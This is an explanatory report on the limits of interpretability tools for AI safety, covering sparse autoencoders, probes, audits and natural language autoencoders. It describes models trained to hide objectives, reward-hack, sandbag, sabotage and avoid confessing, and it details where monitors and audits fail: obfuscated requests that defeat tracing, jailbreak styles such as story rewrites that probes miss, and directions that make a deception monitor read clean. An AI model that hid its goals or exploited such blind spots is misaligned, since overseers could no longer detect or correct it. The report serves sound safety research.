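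In one graph that the researchers present as representative, about 61 per cent of the influence on the answer could be traced to the words of the prompt. The rest started at error nodes. On some prompts the graph showed almost nothing. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Someone trying to get round a model's safeguards might well write this way.

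In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published examples success cases and say that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anyone who read only the examples would overestimate the tool, though the researchers state its limits near the top of the paper.

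Small errors wouldn't guarantee a correct graph either. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, researchers built a toy model whose workings they knew. The model computed its answers in several steps, but the transcoder could describe the computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. Training the transcoder to use few features encouraged this. The researchers also found early signs of the same problem in real language models.

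### Why a partial dictionary is still useful

Researchers can still make discoveries with these tools. Lindsey and colleagues compare theirs to a microscope, which is useful even though it shows only part of an organism. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found features for Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones inside the original model, it answered "Sacramento".

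That experiment works whether or not the dictionary is complete, because the graph suggested a hypothesis and changing the model tested it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* went further and trained a classifier on the structure of such graphs. The classifier could predict when a model's reasoning had gone wrong, and changing individual transcoder features corrected faulty reasoning.

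Barez and colleagues likewise say that SAEs were designed for open-ended discovery. They recommend more direct methods, such as probes, when researchers already know which concept they want to find.

### How far the error has shrunk

Researchers keep changing the model, the size of the dictionary and the number of active features, so it is hard to tell how much of the error they have eliminated since 2024. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a current like-for-like test. It compares several kinds of cross-layer transcoder trained on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. One kind uses JumpReLU, as Anthropic had. The paper's own design lets the transcoder use more of its active features on the layers that are hardest to reproduce.

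| Work | Model | Features in dictionary | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | 18-layer research model | 10 million | 11.5% |
| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 2026, JumpReLU | Qwen3-8B | 1.2 million | 32.2% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 2026, new design | Qwen3-8B | 1.2 million | 27.1% |

The new design cut the error by about five percentage points while using 20 per cent fewer active features, and it produced more complete circuits. It still left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. Anthropic's dictionaries were many times larger than those for Qwen, so the higher Qwen figures aren't evidence that the field regressed.

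The error also varied widely between layers, which the average doesn't show. When every layer got the same number of active features, the error was under 4 per cent in the last layer and over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19 of 36. The new design lowered it in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct in this model, although Barez and colleagues write that they are often easier. They also expect middle layers to contain the richest features.

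Training SAEs on text from a single field seems to help more. The SAEs that *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained this way explained roughly 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's general-purpose collection. A lab could build such SAEs for biology or computer security, but it would have to know in advance which fields to cover.

Other designs reduce the effort of using SAEs well. The design in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) works with different numbers of active features and matches or beats SAEs trained separately for each number. But Barez and colleagues caution that better scores for reconstruction and sparsity don't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. A safety team therefore can't assume that a five-point fall in reconstruction error will lower its miss rate.

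### When no worrying feature is active

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhyming poems. In about half of the poems, they found features for a rhyming word that the model had planned before writing the line. In the other half they found none, and they could not tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead or their dictionary lacked features for the words it had planned.

A safety team that sees no feature for deception can't be sure that the model doesn't represent it. The dictionary may have no such feature, or a more specific feature may have absorbed it. The relevant information may also be in the reconstruction error or in the attention patterns, which Anthropic's graphs treat as given. For example, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model picked "B" because "B" was marked as correct, but not how the model determined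 that 1945 was right.

Sometimes a model fails because a feature is inactive. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. If something suppresses them by mistake, the model may make up an answer. A list of active features would show nothing alarming, because the problem is that the "can't answer" features are inactive.

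An example with invented numbers shows how much a gap in the dictionary can matter. Suppose a team estimates that its feature for some dangerous intention misses 20 per cent of cases. With a 5 per cent prior chance of a flaw and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, as in the earlier calculations, a clean reading lowers the risk to 1.1 per cent. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that the feature doesn't track the form the intention takes in this model at all, the miss rate becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44 per cent, and the risk after a clean reading is 2.4 per cent.

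The team can safely infer only that the features it examined did not respond to the inputs it tried. It can be more confident in a clean result if SAEs from several training runs give the same result, or if a probe for the same concept also detects nothing.

The team can also check the reconstruction error on each input, even without knowing what the error contains. A clean reading is stronger evidence when the error is small, though even perfect reconstruction doesn't rule out feature absorption. When the error is large, as it probably was on the scrambled request for password-stealing software, the team should treat the input as unchecked.

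## How interpretability tools compare with simpler methods on safety tasks

Researchers can give an interpretability tool a task with a known answer and compare its score with that of a simpler method. This tests more directly whether the part of an activation that the tool misses would have changed anyone's judgement about safety, which reconstruction error doesn't show.

### Detecting harmful requests

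In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation, while the SAE probes could use only a few SAE features. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

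The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as repeating a harmful request in capitals.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

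The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the new prompts. So the SAE had dropped information that the probe needed, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed the loss.

Even an AUROC of 0.999 doesn't guarantee a low miss rate, because a lab has to choose a threshold score above which it acts. In an extreme case, one harmless prompt in 1,000 scores higher than every harmful prompt and the rest score lower, which gives an AUROC of 0.999. But a lab that can tolerate false alarms on only one harmless prompt in 2,000 would have to set its threshold so high that it missed every harmful prompt.

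The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

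Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the method that did best on held-back examples, first from five ordinary kinds of probe and then from a list that also included SAE probes. This imitates a researcher choosing a method without seeing the final test. SAE probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but adding them to the list slightly lowered the average test score.

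Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) made no meaningful difference when training examples were few or unbalanced, and did worse than ordinary probes when many labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language, the SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. The researchers could also use ordinary probes to find flaws in datasets, by looking at the texts that scored highest.

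The labels in both studies described the prompts, so neither study involved a planted or natural flaw in the model. After these and similar results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed about what the harmful-intent test showed. He argued that even a perfect SAE decomposition of activations might not lead to probes that generalise better, because that depends on whether a classifier does better with only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that labs care about harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Both points seem fair. The result is weak evidence about how complete SAEs are, but a lab that wants to detect harmful requests should still use the linear probe.

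The task also favoured linear probes because labelled examples were available. Marks expects interpretability to help most when nobody can collect examples that isolate the problem. For instance, it may be hard to find data that separates a model giving its own answer from one giving the answer it thinks a person wants to hear. He and others had earlier used SAE features to stop a classifier of people's biographies from relying on gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive but still thought the general argument held.

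### Finding and steering concepts

Without labelled examples, a safety team has to rely on feature labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well this works with 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features for Gemma 2 models. They generated texts with and without each concept and measured how well different methods could tell them apart:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
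| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts, with no access to the model | 0.914 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 |

The dictionary often contained a useful feature, but the concept's label was on a different one. A team that looked up "deception" in a dictionary and checked the feature with that name would be using the approach in the last row. Counting words probably did so well because many of the concepts were shallow, and it would be less useful for detecting deception.

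AxBench also tested steering, in which researchers change activations to make a model's response include a concept. This checks whether a feature affects behaviour in the way its label suggests. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. LoRA, a low-compute form of extra training, scored 0.615, and SAE features scored 0.165. Choosing the features with labelled examples, which had greatly improved detection, didn't improve steering.

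Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison was unfair to SAEs. They labelled features by matching them to Stack Exchange tags, such as "baseball", and kept only the best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the topics they tried, SAE steering then did about as well as LoRA had in the original tests, though prompting was still better.

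This suggests that poor labels caused much of the original failure. It helps a safety team only where the team can get tagged examples of what it fears, and the team could also use those examples to train a probe.

### Probes for planted triggers and real attacks

The best early result for probes came from tests on sleeper agents, which are models with a planted harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built probes from pairs of generic statements in which the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The probes identified the prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the researchers built them without examples of the behaviour or its trigger.

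The researchers explained that these models very prominently represented whether a prompt would trigger the behaviour, in a form that a simple probe could read. The training that planted the behaviour may have caused this, so the result doesn't measure how often such a probe would miss deception that arises in some other way.

Probes have since moved into commercial use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. Their baseline was another language model with instructions to classify each request. They again used labelled prompts, with no planted flaw in Gemini. The table compares the miss rates of a simple linear probe, the improved probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier:

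| Type of attack | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Request inside a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversation that slowly turns malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Request with a known jailbreak | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Request rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a harmful request surrounded by hundreds of thousands of words of code barely affects it. The selected probe scores short stretches of text and takes the highest score. Using the maximum can cause false alarms if engineers do it carelessly. Another simple probe, which took the peak of a moving average, missed only 1.7 per cent of the long attacks but flagged 75 per cent of harmless conversations about computer security.

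Kramár and colleagues also combine all the error rates into one figure, which is 2.6 per cent for the selected probe and 2.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes sense for a service where nearly all requests are harmless. But someone who saw only the 2.6 per cent would not know that the probe misses more than four in ten attacks rewritten as stories.

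The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. When it passed its low-confidence cases, about 8 per cent of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. This is good evidence for using probes as an extra safety layer.

### Auditing models with hidden flaws

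Gemini's probes are designed to detect one known kind of request, whereas an auditor has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with a model. In 2025 Marks and other researchers set up this task as a game. They trained a model to exploit the system that rewarded it and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found what the model had been trained to conceal. That is impressive, but one failure in four attempts on a single model is compatible with almost any miss rate. It is also unclear how much interpretability contributed to the successes. SAE-based techniques at first looked best, but Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good baseline.

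Some audits have succeeded with conversation alone. Anthropic built an agent that probes a model through hundreds of parallel conversations, and the agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. But the three saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they did.

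Results can be much worse when another team tries to fool the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. One team prepared five models, two of which did this, and gave some models odd but harmless habits as distractions. In the first round, the auditing team missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged the other three models. In a second round, the auditors could also train the models, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

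Probes did better than reading transcripts and prompting, and correctly flagged deception in one of the underperforming models. But they gave false alarms on harmless habits such as double negatives, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them. Training a model on a single correct answer was more useful, because it restored the full abilities of both underperforming models. However, it sometimes improved models that weren't underperforming, so it was more reliable for fixing underperformance than for detecting it.

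AuditBench is large enough for a more systematic comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russian interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This test is lenient, since every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised.

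The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool has another language model write many different pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, and it doesn't read the suspect model's internals.

Tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success from 40 to 47 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models given the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. These results address part of Marks's objection to the harmful-intent test, because the agent had no labelled examples and had to discover the problem itself.

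SAEs did help in some cases. Some of the models were selectively sceptical of AI regulation, and on one version the agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs. With SAE features about governance and regulation to follow up, it noticed in 8. But it noticed in 15 with two tools that only sample text, and in 14 with activation oracles, which describe activations in words much as NLAs do.

In another case, the model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features for the format of programming competitions, which was a useful clue, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles instead of following it up.

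So an audit can miss a flaw even when the tool has produced evidence of it. A lab that judges its audits by how often a tool produces a relevant clue will underestimate how often they miss the problem. The agent in these tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may make better use of the same clues. Better tools can also help, as NLAs did in Anthropic's test with a planted motivation.

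### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers plant flaws so that they have a correct answer to grade the auditors against. But planting a flaw can make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its representations in ways that people can interpret. A flaw that emerges gradually from long and varied training may be spread more thinly across those representations.

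The auditors in a game also know roughly what they are looking for. They know that the model probably has a flaw, and often that it has only one. Researchers can adjust their tools on similar flaws first, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with 12 of their models, but they can't adjust them on a natural flaw that nobody has found yet.

A planted flaw can also be harder to find than a natural one. Taylor and colleagues point out that their underperforming models learned the behaviour directly, without needing to reason about it. A model that reasoned its way to underperforming might reveal this in its chain of thought, but it might also resist attempts to draw out its abilities, which would make it harder to catch.

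How often tools miss a planted flaw depends heavily on how researchers planted it. In AuditBench, the tools' average success rate was 51 per cent on models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. It was 22 per cent on models that learned the same behaviours from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The best tool missed 13 per cent of the planted behaviours in the first group and 42 per cent across all the models.

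A lab that tested this tool only on the first group could accurately report a miss rate of 13 per cent. Assuming a 5 per cent chance of a flaw before the check and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, as in the earlier calculations, finding nothing would lower the chance of a flaw to 0.7 per cent. With a miss rate of 42 per cent, the chance would be 2.3 per cent, about three times as high. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which method of planting flaws best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, and warn that tests built on only one method could create false confidence.

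Labs can also test their tools on natural flaws that people have discovered, such as Claude's habit of answering some English questions in Russian. This avoids the problems with planting flaws but creates a different bias, because people noticed these flaws through the model's behaviour. Labs most need interpretability tools to find flaws that don't show up in behaviour. A tool could find every known flaw and still miss most of those that behavioural testing had missed.

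## Tests in which interpretability methods explain what is not there

In 2009 a team of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the task. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. If each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, testing 10,000 volumes will produce about ten false alarms. Statisticians already had simple corrections for this, but many brain researchers weren't using them.

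Maxime Méloux and colleagues apply the lesson to AI in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They recommend null tests, in which researchers run a method where there is nothing to find and check whether it produces a finding anyway. In one test, they took a copy of BERT, an early Google language model, replaced everything it had learned with random numbers, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe trained on them did better than guessing. The usual correction would remove the correlations, but some other false findings would remain.

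An interpretability tool can leave a lab overconfident by missing things or by finding things that aren't there. Researchers who believe they have found the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests may stop looking for other circuits. If a method would produce an equally convincing explanation for a network that had learned nothing, then by Bayes' rule the explanation is not evidence of what a trained network has learned.

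### Null tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) reported the best-known early null tests. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's answer. The researchers replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. The classifier could no longer recognise anything, so a map of what it relied on should have changed completely. Some methods passed, but others, such as guided backpropagation, still produced maps that outlined the object in the picture, much as a simple edge detector would.

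Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of these results might come from the tasks rather than the methods. If a picture contains one clear object, for example, sensible maps for very different networks might all highlight it. This is a good reason not to reject a method because of one test. But a map that looks the same after researchers erase what the network learned still can't be evidence of what it had learned.

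Researchers often decide what a neuron, a single entry in an activation, stands for by reading the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for the same neurons in the trained BERT model, using sentences from several datasets. A neuron could seem to stand for one simple concept in one dataset and an unrelated one in another. Directions that combine many neurons had the same problem.

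They blamed this partly on the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of English, so the sentences that activate a neuron most are likely to resemble one another whatever the neuron does. People label the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in much the same way. A feature may well mix fewer concepts than a neuron does, but a safety team that has checked a "deception" label on only one collection of text doesn't know whether the label holds on other text.

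Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs often get similar label scores on random and trained networks. They randomised the weights of Pythia models of many sizes in several ways, then trained SAEs on the randomised models. A language model wrote a label for each feature, and the researchers tested how well the label predicted where the feature would activate. Reconstruction error was also similar for random and trained networks in many settings.

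A random network can have features that make sense because its input is ordinary English. Its layers scramble the information about each word without destroying it, so an SAE can recover a feature for, say, the word "Tuesday". Heap and colleagues therefore recommend comparing SAEs with random baselines and measuring how abstract their features are. Good label scores can't replace experiments that a random network couldn't pass, and defenders of SAEs can point to some of these. In one, Anthropic's researchers changed Claude's answer by swapping Texas features for California ones.

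Méloux and colleagues turned the comparison with random networks into a formal test for probes. They train the same probe on the real model and on B random versions of it, and count the number k of random versions on which the probe does at least as well. The chance of seeing such a result if the real model were no different from the random ones is then estimated as:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

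They first tested whether BERT's activations reveal if a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but none beat the random versions by enough to pass, though the gap grew towards the later layers. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed.

In a third experiment, the probes used Pythia 160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers that represent each word before the first layer already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. After the last random layer, the figure was still about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So the model learns something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

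Probes can still be useful. A company that wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks needs a probe that can tell those requests from others, whether the information comes from the model's learned layers or from the words themselves. The source of the information matters when a lab draws a conclusion about the model. A probe for harmful intent may be responding to harmful words in the prompt, in which case finding nothing shows mainly that the prompt had no such words.

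### An edit that works by the wrong route

Changing a model's activations and observing the effect should give better evidence than a correlation. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, a source and a base, and copy part of the source activation into the base run. If the model then gives the answer to the source prompt, the copied part seems to carry the information that determines the answer.

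In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how this test can succeed with a direction the model doesn't use. A two-dimensional example has two directions at right angles, c and d, each of length one. The activation along c varies with the concept, but nothing later in the model uses it. Changing the activation along d would affect the output, but that activation never varies on real data, so the model can't be using it to represent the concept.

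Suppose the source and base activations differ by 2 along c and by 0 along d:

x_source − x_base = 2c

Patching along a direction v of length one gives the base activation the source's value along v and leaves the rest alone:

x_patched = x_base + [v · (x_source − x_base)] v

Patching along c moves the activation by 2 in a direction that nothing reads, so the output stays the same. Patching along d does nothing at all, because the two activations already agree there. But now let v = (c + d)/√2. The source and base differ by 2/√2, or √2, along this direction, so:

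x_patched − x_base = √2 × (c + d)/√2 = c + d

The patch moves the activation by 1 along c and 1 along d. The movement along d changes the output through a route the model never used on either prompt. If the base activation was at −1 along c, the source activation was at +1, and both were at 0 along d, the patched activation is at 0 along c and 1 along d, a position no real text would have produced.

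Researchers often let a computer search for the direction with the largest effect, which makes this mistake more likely. If v lies at an angle θ from c towards d, the patch moves the activation along d by 2 cos θ sin θ, which equals sin 2θ. This is largest when θ is 45 degrees, as in the example.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in the smallest version of GPT-2, on a task where the model must work out who received something, and in the largest version, on a task where it recalls facts. On the first task, they also showed a case where patching worked. Earlier research had already established which part of the model carried the information in that case.

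In a reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attributed the illusions in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the search.

Wu and colleagues question how common these illusions are and how best to recognise them, but their reply doesn't change the arithmetic, so a successful patch still isn't enough to establish that a model uses a direction. Researchers can learn more by patching the two parts of the direction separately and by checking whether real text ever produces activations like the patched one. If Wu and colleagues are right about the definition, neither check is decisive, but both make the mistake easier to catch.

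A safety team searching for a direction that controls deception might find one like v. Patching along it could make the model honest in tests, and a monitor that read it would work as long as c tracked deception. But the model's behaviour does not depend on c. If c stopped tracking deception in a new situation, the monitor could show no sign of deception while the model deceived people.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

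Even a sound experiment may produce results that fit several explanations. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when no amount of the available kind of evidence can single out one answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example. A model receives an input of 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it. With B switched off, the output still always matches the input, so A looks like the complete circuit. B alone also passes this test, as does the circuit with both components. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't identify a single circuit, because A alone and B alone are equally small.

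A different experiment can distinguish between the explanations. If researchers force A to be 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only A. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which experiments would distinguish between the explanations, because a backup route may operate only in certain contexts.

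Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour of a single network, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm and searching for it inside the network didn't give a unique explanation either, because several algorithms could match. Many incompatible circuits remained even after they kept only those that were both accurate and as small as possible.

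An explanation needn't be unique to be useful in situations like those an engineer has already tested. If two explanations both predict what a model will do there, the engineer can use either. But explanations that agree on all the test cases can disagree about new kinds of cases, and a lab deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it will do in those.

The networks trained on abstract algebra show how this can happen in published research. One task uses the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so researchers can check every answer.

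*A Toy Model of Universality* (Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, 2023) explained such networks with matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each reordering corresponds to a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for doing one reordering after the other. On this account, the network represents the two inputs as matrices A and B and scores each possible answer C by the sum of the diagonal entries of ABC⁻¹. That sum is largest when C equals AB, the correct answer.

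In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects and described a different algorithm from the one Chughtai and colleagues had reported. They found that the networks sorted reorderings into sets, such as all those that move the third object to first place, and computed the answer from the sets the inputs belonged to. They cited this disagreement as an example of how hard it is to verify this kind of research.

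Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, then found structure that neither account had included. They also tested explanations more strictly, by trying to turn them into mathematical proofs of how accurate the network is. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained on five objects, and could do so faster than by checking every question. They couldn't get a meaningful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

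This is partly a success, since the third explanation was better than the first two and included a way to demonstrate that. But it took three teams to reach it, even though the networks had only one hidden layer and mathematicians understand the task completely. The first explanation had looked convincing, and a reader could not have told from it what was missing.

### Invented details in natural language autoencoders

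A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in fluent sentences, which makes invented content especially easy to believe. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can check such a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. But researchers can check the statements in it about the passage the model was reading.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims of this kind at what they call a substantial rate. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was reading about Korean historical records, the NLA text named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that 64 per cent of this NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of those about people, places and other entities, and 24 per cent of those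 about details.

The NLAs that Anthropic released for smaller open models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the NLAs' texts into separate claims and had a language model compare each claim with the original passage. They also gave another language model only the NLA text and had it answer multiple-choice questions about the passage, such as its topic.

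| Model the NLA describes | Claims the passage contradicts or doesn't support | Questions answered correctly from the NLA text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

The texts contain a lot of real information, but even more that has no basis in the passage. In one case from Lek and colleagues' tests, the passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA text gave three different names, all wrong. A claim with no basis in the passage may still describe the model correctly, however, because the model might have been predicting something that hadn't yet appeared in the passage.

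More training doesn't seem to fix this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their NLAs trained. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They limited this growth, while keeping most of the gains in useful information, with a training signal that rewards a text for narrowing down the range of possible activations, not just for recovering one.

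The underlying problem, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that the second network only has to recover the activation, so the text has to identify the activation but doesn't have to explain it. If the first network wrote about dogs whenever the passage was about baking, the second could learn that "dogs" means baking.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a similar test. Before the main training, an NLA learns from examples in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking. For this test, Claude wrote false guesses instead. The resulting NLA explained 68 per cent of the variance in activations, compared with 70 per cent for a normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. The normal NLA also made few plausible claims, and their share fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during the main training.

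The researchers have a partial explanation. The last paragraph of an NLA text usually describes the final word of the passage, and even the false guesses tended to quote it correctly. An NLA trained to write only this last paragraph explained 67 per cent of the variance. Training did remove some useless content. When the researchers ended every example with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the NLA dropped it within the first 12 per cent of the main training. The call took up space and couldn't help to identify anything, because it was the same every time.

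In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested separately whether an NLA's text identifies an activation and whether it describes that activation truthfully. The test used an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, with the NLA's own second network as the judge, a choice that should favour the NLA. The judge ranked the right text above one about a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same text with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the judge ranked the original higher only 60.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. On average, rewording a text without changing its meaning disturbed the reconstruction far more than making one of its claims false.

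With only 35 conversations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 73 per cent. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original texts were true. Lek and colleagues found many unsupported claims in an NLA for the same model, so some of the comparisons were probably between two false claims, which would make the judge look worse than it is.

Other tests show that NLAs do pick up what is in the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The NLA descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions in the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess things such as the native language of an essay's author. The model usually did better from NLA descriptions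 of its own activations than from the essay.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran something like a null test. They used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even if it hadn't said so. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 real evaluations. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. This is good evidence that the readings reflect something real about the model.

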